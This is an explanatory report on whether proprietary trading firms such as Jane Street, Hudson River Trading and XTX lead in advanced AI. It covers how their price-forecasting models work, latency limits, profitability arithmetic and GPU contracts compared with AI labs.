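# Do Financial Firms Lead in Advanced AI, and What Would a Lead Mean for Safety?

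## What financial firms build and what leading in AI could mean

Financial firms have used computer programs to pick investments since the 1980s. In the 2020s a few of them began to spend billions of dollars on computing power for artificial intelligence (AI), and they now compete for researchers with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Because they publish very little, some observers have wondered whether a trading firm might have the world's most advanced AI without announcing it, and whether anybody there would have a reason to make it safe.

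"Finance" covers businesses that have little in common, though, and most of them are not candidates for a lead of that kind.

### The firms

A bank takes deposits and lends, and a large one also trades securities for its clients. An asset manager invests other people's money, such as pension savings, for a fee. A hedge fund does this for institutions and wealthy people, with more freedom to borrow and to bet on falling prices, and usually keeps a share of the profit. A quantitative fund, or quant fund, is a hedge fund that uses statistical models to choose most of its trades. A proprietary trading firm trades with its own money and has no outside investors.

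Several of these kinds of firm are market makers. A market maker continuously offers both to buy and to sell the same thing, say at $99.99 and $100.01, and earns the two cents when one customer sells to it and another buys. It can lose money if the price falls while it holds the shares, or if a customer knows something it doesn't. *Finding Signal in the Noise* (2025), an episode of the Signals and Threads podcast from the New York trading firm Jane Street, includes an example from In Young Cho, who helps lead the firm's machine-learning research. A pension fund buys millions of dollars' worth of an index fund on an anonymous exchange. The market maker's program sells it some shares, then more, until the market maker suspects it is missing something and becomes cautious, so the pension fund gets a worse price. If the market maker had known that this was a pension fund doing its routine quarterly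 rebalancing, it could have charged less. A market maker profits by estimating what something is worth slightly better than its rivals do, many thousands of times a day, and machine learning suits that job well.

The categories overlap. Jane Street describes itself as one of the world's largest market makers, and it is also a proprietary trading firm.

Among financial firms, proprietary trading firms and some quant funds build the most AI. XTX Markets, a London firm, uses its own machine-learning systems to forecast prices for more than 53,000 financial instruments. Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds expand AI research investment amid intensifying talent war* lists XTX, Hudson River Trading, Optiver and the bank JPMorgan among the firms with dedicated AI research operations. The Paris fund manager CFM has a laboratory whose staff do longer-term research without having to produce trading signals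 right away.

JPMorgan is a recent arrival. McMurray (2026) reported in September, in *JPMorgan is hiring high-frequency traders for a new 'AI Markets Lab'*, that the bank had put Xi Chen, a New York University professor, in charge of a new group with 12 openings. Chen was looking for people with full-time experience in high-frequency trading (where computers hold positions very briefly) or extensive experience of pre-training, the first and longest stage in building a large AI model. Since JPMorgan has to hire both skills from outside, it is presumably not ahead of the firms that already have them.

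Elsewhere in finance, firms build many small models and buy access to the large ones. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of the firms surveyed used AI. Third parties had supplied about a third of the uses, up from 17% two years earlier, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. So British firms still did most of the work in-house. But only 17% of the uses involved foundation models, the large, multipurpose systems that financial firms would normally license. Fortune (2023) reported that even Citadel, a very rich and technical hedge fund, was negotiating a firm-wide licence for ChatGPT.

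### Trading models and general-purpose models

A trading model is a machine-learning system that a firm trains only to predict prices or choose trades. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from writing software to summarising a contract, and is usually a large language model (LLM), like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An AI lab is a company whose main business is building general-purpose models.

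Writers on finance often fail to distinguish language models from models that predict prices. In Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI*, Byron Gilliam uses "LLMs" for the systems that Jane Street and Hudson River Trading use to predict prices. McMurray writes in *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked* that trading firms train "proprietary LLMs". Some of them may well train LLMs to read news or satellite data. But a network that takes in a stream of orders and outputs a price is not a language model, and making it larger will not enable it to write a paragraph.

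Both kinds of system are normally neural networks, and developers train them in much the same way. A program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the right answer, adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Deep learning means training networks with many layers this way. Almost all of the computation is multiplication and addition, and GPUs, chips first designed for computer graphics, do many of these operations at once. Each operation is called a FLOP. The total FLOP used in training is a common measure of a model's size, and some laws apply only to models above a certain total.

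Nobody can tell the size of a firm's biggest model from the number of its chips. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second can perform about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ in a day. Ten thousand such chips could in principle perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ in a hundred days, though real chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The firm could use all of that computation to train one very large model, split it among a hundred thousand small experiments, or use the chips to run finished models.

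### From Renaissance to deep learning

The mathematician and former codebreaker Jim Simons started the firm that became Renaissance Technologies in 1978. His first recruit, Leonard Baum, had co-invented an algorithm for inferring the hidden states behind a noisy sequence of observations. The algebraist James Ax extended Baum's models, and in 1988 the firm opened its Medallion fund, which eventually traded entirely on models. That same year, David E. Shaw, who had taught computer science at Columbia University, founded D. E. Shaw & Co. to find pricing anomalies by computer. Renaissance hired Peter Brown and Robert Mercer, both specialists in computational linguistics, from IBM in 1993, so people have been moving between language research and trading for over thirty years.

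By Gilliam's account in Blockworks, firms had become about equally good at pattern-matching by the mid-2000s, so they competed on speed, and in the 2010s on unusual data, such as satellite counts of cars in shop car parks. The models could be quite simple. Cho still recommends something like linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs, when there are few data points. When there are more inputs with more complicated interactions, she uses deep learning, which now takes up most of her time. Hudson River Trading has worked on deep learning for more than a decade, according to its *Machine Learning at HRT*.

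### The claim that finance leads

In May 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel toured a Jane Street data centre in Texas that holds 4,032 GPUs in 56 racks, according to Jane Street's *A look inside our newest data center*. The economist Alex Tabarrok linked to the tour in *Dwarkesh in the Datacenter*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, and commented, "It's extraordinary how much compute goes into finance." He added that he had once predicted that the AIs of finance would be the first to become conscious, "since they have the most compute."

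The remark is made in passing and without figures, so it would be unfair to treat it as a worked-out thesis. But most people who suspect that finance leads in AI probably reason the same way: the most advanced AI will appear where the most computing power is, and the most computing power is in finance. Both premises are open to doubt. XTX Markets claims an "unrivalled level of computational resources in the trading industry", but that compares it only with other trading firms, a much smaller group than everyone working on AI. And even a firm with more chips than anyone else might use them on something narrow.

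The trading firms encourage the comparison with AI labs. Jane Street's *Exploring new frontiers in machine learning* invites readers to think of the company as "a research lab with a trading desk attached to it" and calls deep learning the future of quantitative trading. The page is meant to recruit researchers who could go to an AI lab instead, so it probably presents the firm's research in a flattering light.

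Gilliam makes a stronger claim than the firms do. He argues that they "have had to become AI labs themselves", since no model on sale from OpenAI or Anthropic can turn years of market data into a good price forecast for two minutes from now. Deep learning needs data and money, and trading firms have plenty of both. He also quotes Ron Minsky, who co-leads technology at Jane Street, as calling trading "AGI complete". AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Minsky reasons that anything in the world can affect what an asset is worth, so a firm that keeps improving its price predictions will eventually run into every unsolved problem on the way to AGI.

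That may be true of perfect prediction, but a trading firm only needs to be a bit more accurate than its competitors over the next second or the next hour. A model can do that using patterns in recent orders, without any information about elections or droughts. Gilliam argues that forecasting is so specialised that Anthropic's Mythos, one of the strongest general-purpose models of 2026, is no use for two-minute forecasts. If so, a system made for two-minute forecasts is unlikely to be much use for the things Mythos does.

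### Five senses of leading

Much of the disagreement comes from people using "ahead" for different things. At least five are worth keeping apart.

A firm leads in *resources* if it has more of the inputs to AI (chips, money, data and skilled staff) than others have. Showing this requires chip counts (including rented chips), contracts and payrolls, both for the firm and for the AI labs. The public figures on trading firms are patchy. In a ranking McMurray compiled from company websites and job advertisements, XTX gives "over 25,000 GPUs", Hudson River Trading says only that its fleet is "larger than most national labs", and Citadel Securities, a market maker, gives no number.

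A financial firm leads in *general ability* if its best model can do more kinds of task, or harder ones, than anybody else's. The natural evidence is scores on the public tests that AI labs use, or a product that outsiders can try. A firm that kept a general-purpose model for internal use would provide neither, so outsiders would have to look for indirect signs, such as the size of its training runs or the kind of people it hires.

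*Ability at the firm's own task* means, for a trading firm, predicting prices and trading on the predictions better than any rival system. The ideal evidence would be every firm's forecasts scored on the same data, but firms have strong reasons to keep their forecasts private. The alternative is to compare profit or, better, excess return, which is profit beyond what the risks taken would ordinarily earn. Even excess return depends on faster connections, cheaper borrowing, good clients and luck as well as the quality of the model. *Éveken át mindenkinél több pénzt csináltak* ("For years they made more money than anyone"), a Hungarian report (Horváth, 2026), describes Jane Street's historically large loss in the summer of 2026. Even if the firm's trading models were the best in the world in spring, the loss is weak evidence that they had become poor by August.

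*Extent of use* is how much of a firm's or a sector's work involves AI, whoever built it. Surveys can measure this, but the result depends heavily on the definition. Three quarters of the British firms in the Bank of England survey used AI in some form. Yet AI-driven funds managed only about 1.2% to 1.4% of hedge fund assets in 2022 to 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. These figures are compatible because the first includes any firm that uses AI anywhere, while the second includes a fund only if the description of its strategy explicitly mentions AI techniques. The second figure also leaves out proprietary trading firms, which are not hedge funds. Using two independent measures helps. *Generative AI and Asset Management*, for example, checks its estimate of how far funds rely on generative AI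 against a survey of fund managers.

The last sense is *authority*, meaning how much a machine may decide and carry out before a person approves it. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a Bank of England speech from May 2024, Hall considers "deep trading agents", neural networks that would both select and execute trading strategies. Business Insider's *Here are 11 AI experts to know* describes Bridgewater, the world's largest hedge fund, as working on a similar "artificial investor" that would form theories about markets and trade client money on them. Judging a firm's position requires knowing who can overrule the system, how quickly, and how much money moves in the meantime.

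Counting AI uses is a poor way to measure how much firms let AI decide, because a single use can cover a firm's entire business. The Stack, a technology news site, reported from the same British survey that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making but only one in 50 was fully autonomous. In a 2016 story that Markets Media reprinted, Zar Amrolia, then co-chief executive of XTX, said, "We don't have any human decision making in trading." XTX had 74 employees at the time. Some of them watched the algorithms to check that they worked as intended, so people still controlled the system even though they didn't decide individual trades.

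Jane Street is near the front in resources for AI but well behind in general-purpose models. It has tens of thousands of GPUs, and its net trading revenue in 2025 was $39.6 billion, more than the trading businesses of Goldman Sachs or JPMorgan brought in. *美国版“幻方量化”，没做DeepSeek，但押注Anthropic 爆赚50倍* (桦林舞王, 2026), the Chinese article that gives this revenue figure, contrasts Jane Street with High-Flyer, the quant fund behind the AI lab DeepSeek. Jane Street has released no general-purpose model comparable to DeepSeek's. In 2024 it bought about 3.33 million Anthropic shares for nearly $100 million when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its stake, and by June 2026 they had risen more than fiftyfold. The investment lets Jane Street profit from general-purpose AI but doesn't give it a frontier model of its own. Jane Street also seems to give its systems less authority than XTX did in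 2016. It says that its work "blends human intuition" with research, and when Cho started there as a trader, she had to learn how to answer the phone to brokers.

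## How trading models work and how they differ from general-purpose models

Traders on an electronic exchange place orders by sending messages. For each share, the exchange keeps an order book, which lists all the standing offers to buy or sell it, with prices and quantities. Whenever somebody adds or cancels an offer or makes a trade, the exchange updates the book and sends out a short message describing the change. Exchanges such as Nasdaq run a program that handles one event at a time. They send the messages by multicast, a network technique that delivers the same message to all subscribers at once and is the subject of Signals and Threads' *Multicast and the Markets* (2020). Every firm that pays for the feed therefore gets the same data at almost the same moment.

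### From message to order

A market maker whose model values a share at $100.00 might offer to buy it at $99.99 and sell it at $100.01. Somebody then buys 500 shares from another seller, and the exchange sends out a message.

A single share can have a million such events in a day, according to Sylvain Gugger, a machine-learning engineer at Jane Street, in Signals and Threads' *The Uncertain Art of Accelerating ML Models* (2024). Because the events come in bursts, Gugger reckons a program can spend only a couple of microseconds (millionths of a second) on each if it is to keep up. If they were spread evenly over an American trading day, it would have more than 20 milliseconds for each. Jane Street also records when each message reached its own network, and trusts that time more than the exchange's.

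Next, the model revises its estimate. Blockworks quotes Ron Minsky of Jane Street as telling Dwarkesh Patel that the purpose is to "predict a fair value for a thing". For a market maker, that is close to predicting what the price will be a little later.

In older systems, a person decided which features to feed into the model. A feature is a number, calculated from the raw data, that someone expects to be informative. A typical one is order-book imbalance. If buyers want 9,000 shares near the current price and sellers offer only 1,000, the price is more likely to rise than to fall. A linear regression then combined the features into a forecast.

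Newer systems feed the messages into a neural network with much less preparation. One common type, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), keeps a summary of past messages, updates it with each new one and calculates a forecast from it. Training adjusts the network so that its forecasts better match what the price did next, such as its change over the following minute. If order-book imbalance improves the forecasts, the network will learn something like it without anyone programming it in.

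Suppose the new estimate is $100.012. A separate rule turns this number into orders. The firm is still offering to sell at $100.01, which is now less than it thinks the share is worth, so the program cancels its buy and sell offers and replaces them with offers to buy at $100.00 and sell at $100.02. If the firm already owns more shares than it wants, the rule might leave the selling price at $100.01 to sell some of them. A firm that isn't a market maker would compare the forecast with the cost of trading, and usually do nothing.

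Ignoring low-confidence forecasts can make the remaining ones much more reliable. Robinson gives an example in *treating trading data as language* in which forecasts ten steps ahead had an average F1 score of 0.48. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and missed cases.) Keeping only forecasts with at least 90% confidence raised the score to 0.82, but a threshold like this also means fewer trades.

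An order then has to pass the risk limits. Iain Dunning of Hudson River Trading said in a podcast interview, Odd Lots' *How Hudson River Trading Actually Uses AI* (2025), that no neural network at his firm sends orders directly to an exchange. The model proposes a plan, and separate layers of software that people have audited heavily check it and carry it out. Staff also run daily sanity checks on the models' outputs.

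In Signals and Threads' *Wrestling the World into Rows* (2026), Minsky describes a similar aim of capping total risk with fairly simple systems that are independent of the trading strategy. Even a simple cap depends on knowing contract sizes and price units. Crude oil futures are quoted per barrel, but a contract covers a thousand barrels, and some data sources quote in cents while others use dollars. Eric Mannes, who helps lead Jane Street's work on data from outside the exchanges, warns that a firm that confuses such units can trade a hundred times more than it meant to. On 20 April 2020, an oil contract settled at a negative price. Many trading and risk programs assumed that prices are always positive, and Mannes suspects that some firms that would normally have bought were unable to send orders.

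After the trading day, the firm retrains the model on the new data. *Jane Street on GPUs, Trading, and Hiring*, a summary of Patel's interview by the blogger songkwwwwwww, lists continual retraining among the main uses for computing power that would otherwise be idle.

### Noise, change and competition

Cho, the Jane Street researcher, borrows a colleague's comparison to explain why this is so hard. It is like building a language model with a hundred times the usual amount of text, when 99% of it is garbage and nobody can tell you which parts. Because prices come from millions of people acting at once, she expects even a good model to explain only a very small part of how prices move.

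Competition removes many of the patterns that do exist. If a share reliably rose at three o'clock, traders would buy it at five to three, the rise would come earlier, and the pattern would soon disappear. Staff at Jane Street call markets "anti-inductive" for this reason. Mannes contrasts them with physics, where discovering an effect doesn't make it go away. Hudson River Trading also describes adversaries who adapt to its behaviour and train against its latest models.

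A firm's own orders change the market too. Historical data includes other traders' reactions to past events, but not how they would have reacted to a new model's orders. So a strategy that looks profitable on past data may do worse in live trading, even if the firm tested it correctly.

Markets also change abruptly. Cho has been surprised that something like a financial crisis seems to happen about once a year, and afterwards a model's inputs may relate differently to later prices. The task of recognising handwritten digits, by contrast, has hardly changed in decades. Gugger says that BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, works as well now as it did then, while a trading strategy from a couple of years ago may have stopped working.

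Results from a forecasting contest that Jane Street ran suggest how much retraining can matter. One entrant, E. Volkova, measured what each part of the entry contributed, according to vankyle00's collection of the best write-ups. Refitting the model every day added 0.0080 to the score, while work on features added about 0.0030 and averaging six models added 0.0007. This is one entry in one contest, but it fits what the firms say about their own models.

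With so much noise, researchers can easily find patterns that aren't there. If a hundred researchers each test one worthless idea, and one in twenty such ideas passes by luck, the firm will have about five "discoveries". Cho worries that the same thing can happen when colleagues separately explore similar ideas on the same data, each believing that their own test is valid.

Historical test data can also contain information from later dates. Data vendors correct old records, so a model tested on the corrected version benefits from facts nobody had at the time. Using a recent language model to interpret old documents is worse, because its training text may well include later events, such as Enron's collapse. Mannes thinks stronger models make careful data work more valuable, because they are better at learning from leaked information.

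### How far large networks have replaced handcrafted features

Hudson River Trading has gone furthest, at least by its own account. Dunning told Odd Lots that large models trained on huge amounts of data have completely overtaken the old approach there. He cites the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Rich Sutton's 2019 argument that general methods with more computation have, over time, beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Dunning finds raw exchange data by far the most useful input for forecasts of minutes or hours. News and company filings matter more over several days.

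The drawback of such a model is that nobody can explain why it makes a particular forecast. Dunning expects this of a system that is already superhuman at short-term prediction. The claim that it is superhuman is believable, but outperforming humans at this task is a low bar because no human can read a million messages a day.

People at Jane Street are more cautious. Mannes agrees that researchers will handcraft fewer features as models improve. But Minsky said on Signals and Threads that he is not fully persuaded by the bitter lesson, because many kinds of trade still have little data, and there it helps to start from what people have learned in other markets. Cho says that when the pandemic began, a trader who understood why a small model worked could guess how its numbers should change and adjust them by hand, but there is no comparable way to adjust a large network. According to songkwwwwwww,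 Jane Street still relies on human judgement on days when markets are extreme, which are also a market maker's most profitable days.

The two firms probably disagree less than they seem to. Dunning is talking mainly about intraday trading on exchanges, where every stock generates an enormous amount of data. Jane Street also trades bonds, which firms have been slower to automate, and does part of its business by chat and voice. In those areas, there may be only a handful of past examples of a given trade, and a large network would mostly learn noise from them.

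### Speed against size

Minsky told Patel that for some of its strategies, Jane Street has to answer a message in under 100 nanoseconds to be competitive. Light travels about 30 metres in that time. The firm uses FPGAs, chips whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure for a particular calculation, and connects them directly to the network fibre. They can start sending a reply before the whole message has arrived.

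The benchmarking organisation STAC tested equipment from AMD and Exegy that began sending an order as little as 13.9 nanoseconds after receiving the last bit of data it needed. That leaves most of the 100 nanoseconds for the decision, but the neural networks that firms use to compare hardware need far longer.

STAC also runs a benchmark with three LSTMs of different sizes. The table gives the time within which each LSTM produced 99% of its forecasts on two systems. One is a GPU system from NVIDIA's *Achieving Single-Digit Microsecond Latency Inference for Capital Markets*. The other is an FPGA system that STAC audited, which was the fastest in any public submission for this test at the time.

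| Benchmark network | Approximate relative size | GPU (NVIDIA) | FPGA (STAC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM_A | 1 | 4.7 microseconds | under 2 microseconds |
| LSTM_B | 6 | 7.1 microseconds | under 3 microseconds |
| LSTM_C | 200 | 15.8 microseconds | under 8 microseconds |

Even the smallest network may need nearly twenty times the 100 nanoseconds. The GPU figures also make the hardware look slightly faster than it is, because NVIDIA's program does part of the calculation before the new data arrives and leaves that part out of the timing.

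Latency grows more slowly than model size, up to a point. NVIDIA also published code for three similar networks on another GPU. The smallest has 160,000 weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and takes 3.5 microseconds on average. The largest has 16.7 million, about a hundred times as many, and takes 13.2 microseconds. Passing data between processors takes about 2.4 microseconds in both cases, so the calculation itself takes roughly ten times as long in the larger network. But that network already uses 184 of the GPU's 186 processing units, because all the weights have to fit in the small, fast memory next to the circuits that use them. A much bigger model would have to fetch weights from slower memory or spread them over several chips. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, had 175 billion weights, about ten thousand times as many as the largest of these networks.

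AI labs can also save money by processing requests from many users together. Dunning's firm can't wait to collect a batch of requests, because the market keeps moving.

These limits affect research from the start. Cho's group used to look for the best model first and then work out how to run it. For some models, the group now starts with the hardware, works out which models could run fast enough on it, and looks for the best one among those.

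Trading firms therefore use large models for slower decisions. According to songkwwwwwww, Jane Street uses very simple models for decisions made in under 100 nanoseconds, progressively smarter ones between microseconds and milliseconds, and large, complex ones for decisions over hours or days. A strategy can combine models that work at different speeds. Hudson River Trading, for instance, sometimes buys a share because of where it expects the price to be in several days, and may use a short-term model to decide when to buy.

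Some cases fall in between. Marc Khoury, a researcher at Hudson River Trading, told Blockworks that large models can predict a minute ahead but are "not fast enough to monetize it". The likelier explanation is that faster firms trade on most of the predictable movement early in the minute, so a forecast that arrives a little late is correct but no longer profitable. Gilliam instead takes Khoury to mean that the calculation needs most of the minute, but this doesn't fit his own guess that an advanced language model might take a million times longer than 100 nanoseconds, which is only a tenth of a second. Khoury's job is largely to find the most accurate model available at each speed.

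In *Scaling Deep Learning in Financial Markets*, a 2026 conference talk, Dunning describes "foundation models" for markets that make forecasts "at microsecond scale". NVIDIA's figures suggest that a network that produces an output within a few microseconds on a single GPU has at most a few million weights. So either these models are large only by the standards of trading, or the largest of them run less often. In 2024 Minsky said that Jane Street's models tended to be smaller than the largest language models and to process far more data per unit of computation.

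### Why a barely accurate model can be very profitable

Dunning suggests that a model might be right about 50.1% of the time. To get rich from that, a firm has to bet very often, and a formula known as the fundamental law of active management, which Richard Grinold published in 1989, says how often:

risk-adjusted return = forecast correlation × √(number of independent bets)

The risk-adjusted return is the average yearly excess return divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much the excess return varies from year to year. The forecast correlation is 0 if forecasts are unrelated to later price changes and 1 if they match them perfectly.

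A trading firm might make 10,000 bets a year, or about 40 each trading day, using forecasts that have a correlation of 0.02 with actual price movements. If we measure each movement in units of its usual size, and the firm bets more when its forecast is stronger, the average profit per bet is 0.02 and the standard deviation is about 1, fifty times as much. A single bet is almost pure luck, because a correlation of 0.02 means the firm gets the direction right about 50.6% of the time.

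Over 10,000 bets, the average profits add up to 200. Lucky and unlucky results partly cancel, so their standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of bets, to 100. The risk-adjusted return is 200 divided by 100, or 2, compared with roughly 0.4 for the US stock market over the long run. If yearly results follow a bell curve, the firm loses money in about one year out of 44.

If a firm wins 50.1% of its bets, as in Dunning's figure, and stakes the same amount on each at even odds, its average profit is 0.2% of the stake. It then needs a million independent bets a year to reach a Sharpe ratio of 2. That is about 4,000 per trading day, or four on each of a thousand stocks, which an automated firm can easily manage.

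However, this result depends heavily on the bets being independent. Suppose the profits on any two of the 10,000 bets have a correlation of just 0.01, because many of the shares react to the same news about interest rates. The average total is still 200, but the standard deviation rises from 100 to about 1,005. The risk-adjusted return drops from 2 to about 0.2, and the firm loses money in about 42 years out of a hundred. With this much correlation, adding more bets can't raise the risk-adjusted return above 0.2.

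Firms can remove some shared risks by balancing purchases with sales of similar shares. They have a harder time removing the risk of an error in the model, which would affect every bet that uses it, or the risk that rivals with similar data have made the same trades and will all want to sell at once. If a structural change shifted the correlation from 0.02 to −0.02, the same 10,000 bets would lose money as reliably as they had made it.

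The formula also ignores trading costs. Say a $100 share typically moves 10 cents in a minute. With a correlation of 0.02, the forecast is worth about 0.2 cents on an average trade. If the two quoted prices are two cents apart, a firm that buys at the higher one and later sells at the lower one pays two cents, far more than the forecast is worth. A market maker on the other side collects the two cents, and the same forecast helps it avoid quoting a bad price. Over a full day the typical movement is nearer $2, which makes the forecast worth four cents at the same correlation, so the first firm can also trade profitably. It gets far fewer bets from each share, though, so it needs a higher correlation to do equally well. This is one reason to use a larger, slower and more accurate model for longer holding periods.

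Finally, the 0.02 is an estimate. With 10,000 independent observations, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.01, so after a year the firm has a result two standard errors above zero. That would be decent evidence for a single model the firm had chosen in advance, but much weaker evidence for a model picked as the best of a hundred.

### What carries over to general ability

Developers train both kinds of model in much the same way, so experience of training one carries over almost completely to the other. Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and Hudson River Trading treats market events as tokens. Khoury puts the firm's data at the equivalent of trillions of tokens in *Foundation Models for Automated Trading*, comparable to what frontier language models train on. The researcher Juho Kanniainen told Robinson that the same kinds of model work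 for words and for order-book messages as long as there are patterns to find. He says these patterns arise in markets because trading algorithms keep reacting to one another.

Engineering skills also carry over. Hudson River Trading's job advertisement *AI Research Engineer, Pre-Training* lists writing efficient GPU code, loading data quickly, dividing a training run among many chips, and keeping the run going when hardware fails, all of which an AI lab needs. Trading firms also have long experience of making computers respond quickly, which is useful for serving models to users.

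But the match is imperfect. A trading model does relatively little calculation on each byte of data, so its GPUs can easily sit idle waiting for data, and Gugger says that Jane Street sometimes needs algorithms that chip designers neglect because language models don't use them. Some evidence also suggests that the firm was behind in 2024. Gugger described cases where he made a colleague's training run four times faster by changing five lines of code, because people new to machine learning were making mistakes that outsiders had already learned to avoid. Jane Street has hired and built a great deal since then, so this is weak evidence of its current level.

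A trained trading model's abilities don't carry over to general-purpose tasks. A network that only predicts prices has no command of language. It also doesn't need to plan, because it makes the same kind of prediction repeatedly and another program decides how to act on it. A firm could train a network to do a kind of planning, such as choosing a sequence of orders to sell a million shares during a day without pushing the price down, but this wouldn't prepare it to organise a research project. Searching the web or running code also requires training on such tasks, which a market feed doesn't contain.

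Hudson River Trading's recruitment fits this division. *AI Researcher, LLMs*, another of the firm's job advertisements, describes a team that builds language models "from scratch", beginning with the software that divides text into tokens. The team belongs to the same laboratory that makes the market models, so the firm evidently expects people and equipment to be useful for both. But it would be unlikely to build language models from scratch if its market models already had a useful command of language.

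Some systems mix the two. Hudson River Trading's market models take in language as well as prices. Jump Trading, another proprietary trading firm, reports in a conference talk, *Domain-Adapted Agents for Quantitative Research at Scale*, that it has adapted large language models to turn text into live trading signals. But such systems get their skill with language from training on text. A firm that wanted its own general-purpose model would need that text, and would then have to train the model to follow instructions and use tools, however good its price forecasts were.

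## Computing power, money and staff compared with the AI labs

A trading firm would need many chips, as well as text, to train its own frontier model. Alex Tabarrok wrote on Marginal Revolution that the AIs of finance "have the most compute." This claim is easier to check than the rest of the case that finance leads in AI, because chips are easier to count than ability.

The figures for trading firms vary in reliability. Some come from signed contracts, others from newspaper reports with unnamed sources, and many from job advertisements, where firms want to sound well equipped.

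### Contracts and buildings

Jane Street has the largest computing contract that both sides have confirmed. In April 2026 CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, announced that Jane Street had committed about $6 billion to use its data centres (CoreWeave, 2026). The chips will include NVIDIA's Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, which most data centres were installing in 2025. The announcement gives no end date, so outsiders can only guess how much Jane Street will spend each year. A CoreWeave sales executive added that Jane Street "operates like a frontier lab", but he had a commercial interest in praising a customer.

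Jane Street bought $1 billion of CoreWeave's shares at the same time and invested a further $3 billion in December, according to Hedgeweek's *Jane Street invests further $3bn in AI cloud provider CoreWeave*. This money buys no computing, so adding it to the $6 billion would overstate Jane Street's contract by two thirds. It may help to protect the supply, though, because Jane Street will only get all the computing it ordered if CoreWeave can afford to build it. CoreWeave expected capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026 on revenue of about $13 billion, and its unsecured bonds were trading at 80 to 85 cents on the dollar.

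Hudson River Trading became a CoreWeave customer in March 2026 and signed a much larger multi-year contract in August (Faridi, 2026, *Hudson River Trading Expands Partnership With CoreWeave For Advanced AI Infrastructure*). The contract is confirmed, but its price is not public. The figure of "billions" in Channel Insider's *Hudson River Trading Expands CoreWeave Partnership in Multibillion-Dollar AI Deal* (2026) comes from Bloomberg.

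Citadel Securities signed a contract with Google in 2024 and, as far as McMurray could tell, has no data centres of its own. It relies heavily on TPUs, chips that Google designs for AI, and told Bloomberg that they were four times as powerful as GPUs and 30% cheaper. That can't be true of GPUs in general. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) puts Google's TPUv7 at about 2.3 times the speed of NVIDIA's H100, a GPU from 2022. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs are about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Citadel Securities was probably comparing TPUs with older GPUs, or timing them on its own models.

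XTX Markets opened the first data centre of its own in Kajaani, Finland, in November 2026. It has 22.5 megawatts of power, according to ServerNews' *Квант-трейдеры XTX Markets запустили в Финляндии собственный ЦОД мощностью 22,5 МВт* (2026) ("Quant traders XTX Markets launch their own 22.5 MW data centre in Finland"). XTX had spent more than €400 million on the project by then. Data Center Dynamics' *XTX Markets to build data center campus in Kajaani, Finland* (January 2025) described the original plan, which was to spend more than €1 billion and put up as many as five buildings. XTX expects to open the second in 2027 and the third in 2028. According to BeBeez, it has also said that it was reviewing its longer-term plans because Finland might change its electricity tax.

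### Press reports and job advertisements

The largest figure, which is unconfirmed, comes from a September 2026 Bloomberg report that Jane Street had signed a five-year contract worth about $13 billion with Crusoe, another company that rents out GPUs. Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter. Reuters repeated the report in *Crusoe signs $13 billion AI cloud deal with Jane Street* (2026), and neither company immediately answered its questions.

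Jane Street has also held early talks about new data centres with another 100 to 200 megawatts, again according to Bloomberg's sources. The Chinese journalist 杨, in *报道：Jane Street拟自建数据中心以应对算力短缺* ("Report: Jane Street plans its own data centres to deal with a computing shortage"), adds on-the-record figures from Ron Minsky. In May 2026 he said the firm was running tens of thousands of GPUs, expected to have hundreds of thousands before long, and wanted ten times as much computing power overall. He also said no single site can get enough electricity for all of it, so the firm has to spread its GPUs across several sites. This suits a firm that trains many separate models, but makes it harder to train one enormous model.

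For other firms, the only source is often McMurray's survey of websites and job advertisements. The survey gives XTX's total as "over 25,000 GPUs", up from 20,000 in 2024, and BeBeez traces the same number to advertisements for data-centre staff in New York and Singapore. Susquehanna advertises "thousands" of GPUs, Jump Trading thousands of GPUs and TPUs, and the smaller firm Quadrature 2,000. Tower Research mentions clusters of "thousands of nodes", but a node may hold eight GPUs or none, so the number of GPUs is unclear. DRW gives no total but has rented a dedicated cluster of Blackwell chips.

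Hudson River Trading says it has clusters "larger than most national labs", but a firm could achieve that with a few thousand GPUs. The US Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, and only a handful of them run very large supercomputers.

XTX's storage may be more unusual than its chips. It advertises an exabyte, or a million terabytes, while most of its rivals talk of petabytes, which are a thousand times smaller. The 15 trillion tokens of text on which Meta trained its Llama 3 language model in 2024 would take up about 60 terabytes, so XTX could store more than ten thousand copies. But market data is noisy, so a model may learn less from a terabyte of it than from a terabyte of text.

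### The labs in the same units

GPUs differ so much in speed that a simple count can mislead by a factor of eight. Epoch AI therefore converts every chip into H100-equivalents. It takes the number of 8-bit operations the chip can do per second, divides by the H100's number, and multiplies by the number of chips. (An 8-bit number is a rough one with few digits. Chips handle rough numbers faster than precise ones.)

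Jane Street doesn't state which chips its Texas site uses, but they are very probably NVIDIA Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100s, which puts the whole site at around 10,000 H100-equivalents. The firm gives 4,032 GPUs in 56 racks, or 72 per rack, which matches NVIDIA's NVL72 design. That design exists in two Blackwell versions (GB200 and GB300) and in the newer Vera Rubin version, and all three appear in Tom's Hardware's *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's engineering superlab*. Vera Rubin is unlikely because the Texas racks were already running in May 2026, when cloud companies were only starting to install it. songkwwwwwww also reports that Jane Street had to adapt its software to ARM processors, the kind in NVIDIA's latest servers, and that its engineers compare against the GB200 when planning cooling.

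The estimates for the labs come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The table's figures for the trading firms are upper limits, which assume that every GPU is a Blackwell and that Jane Street's "tens of thousands" means just under 100,000.

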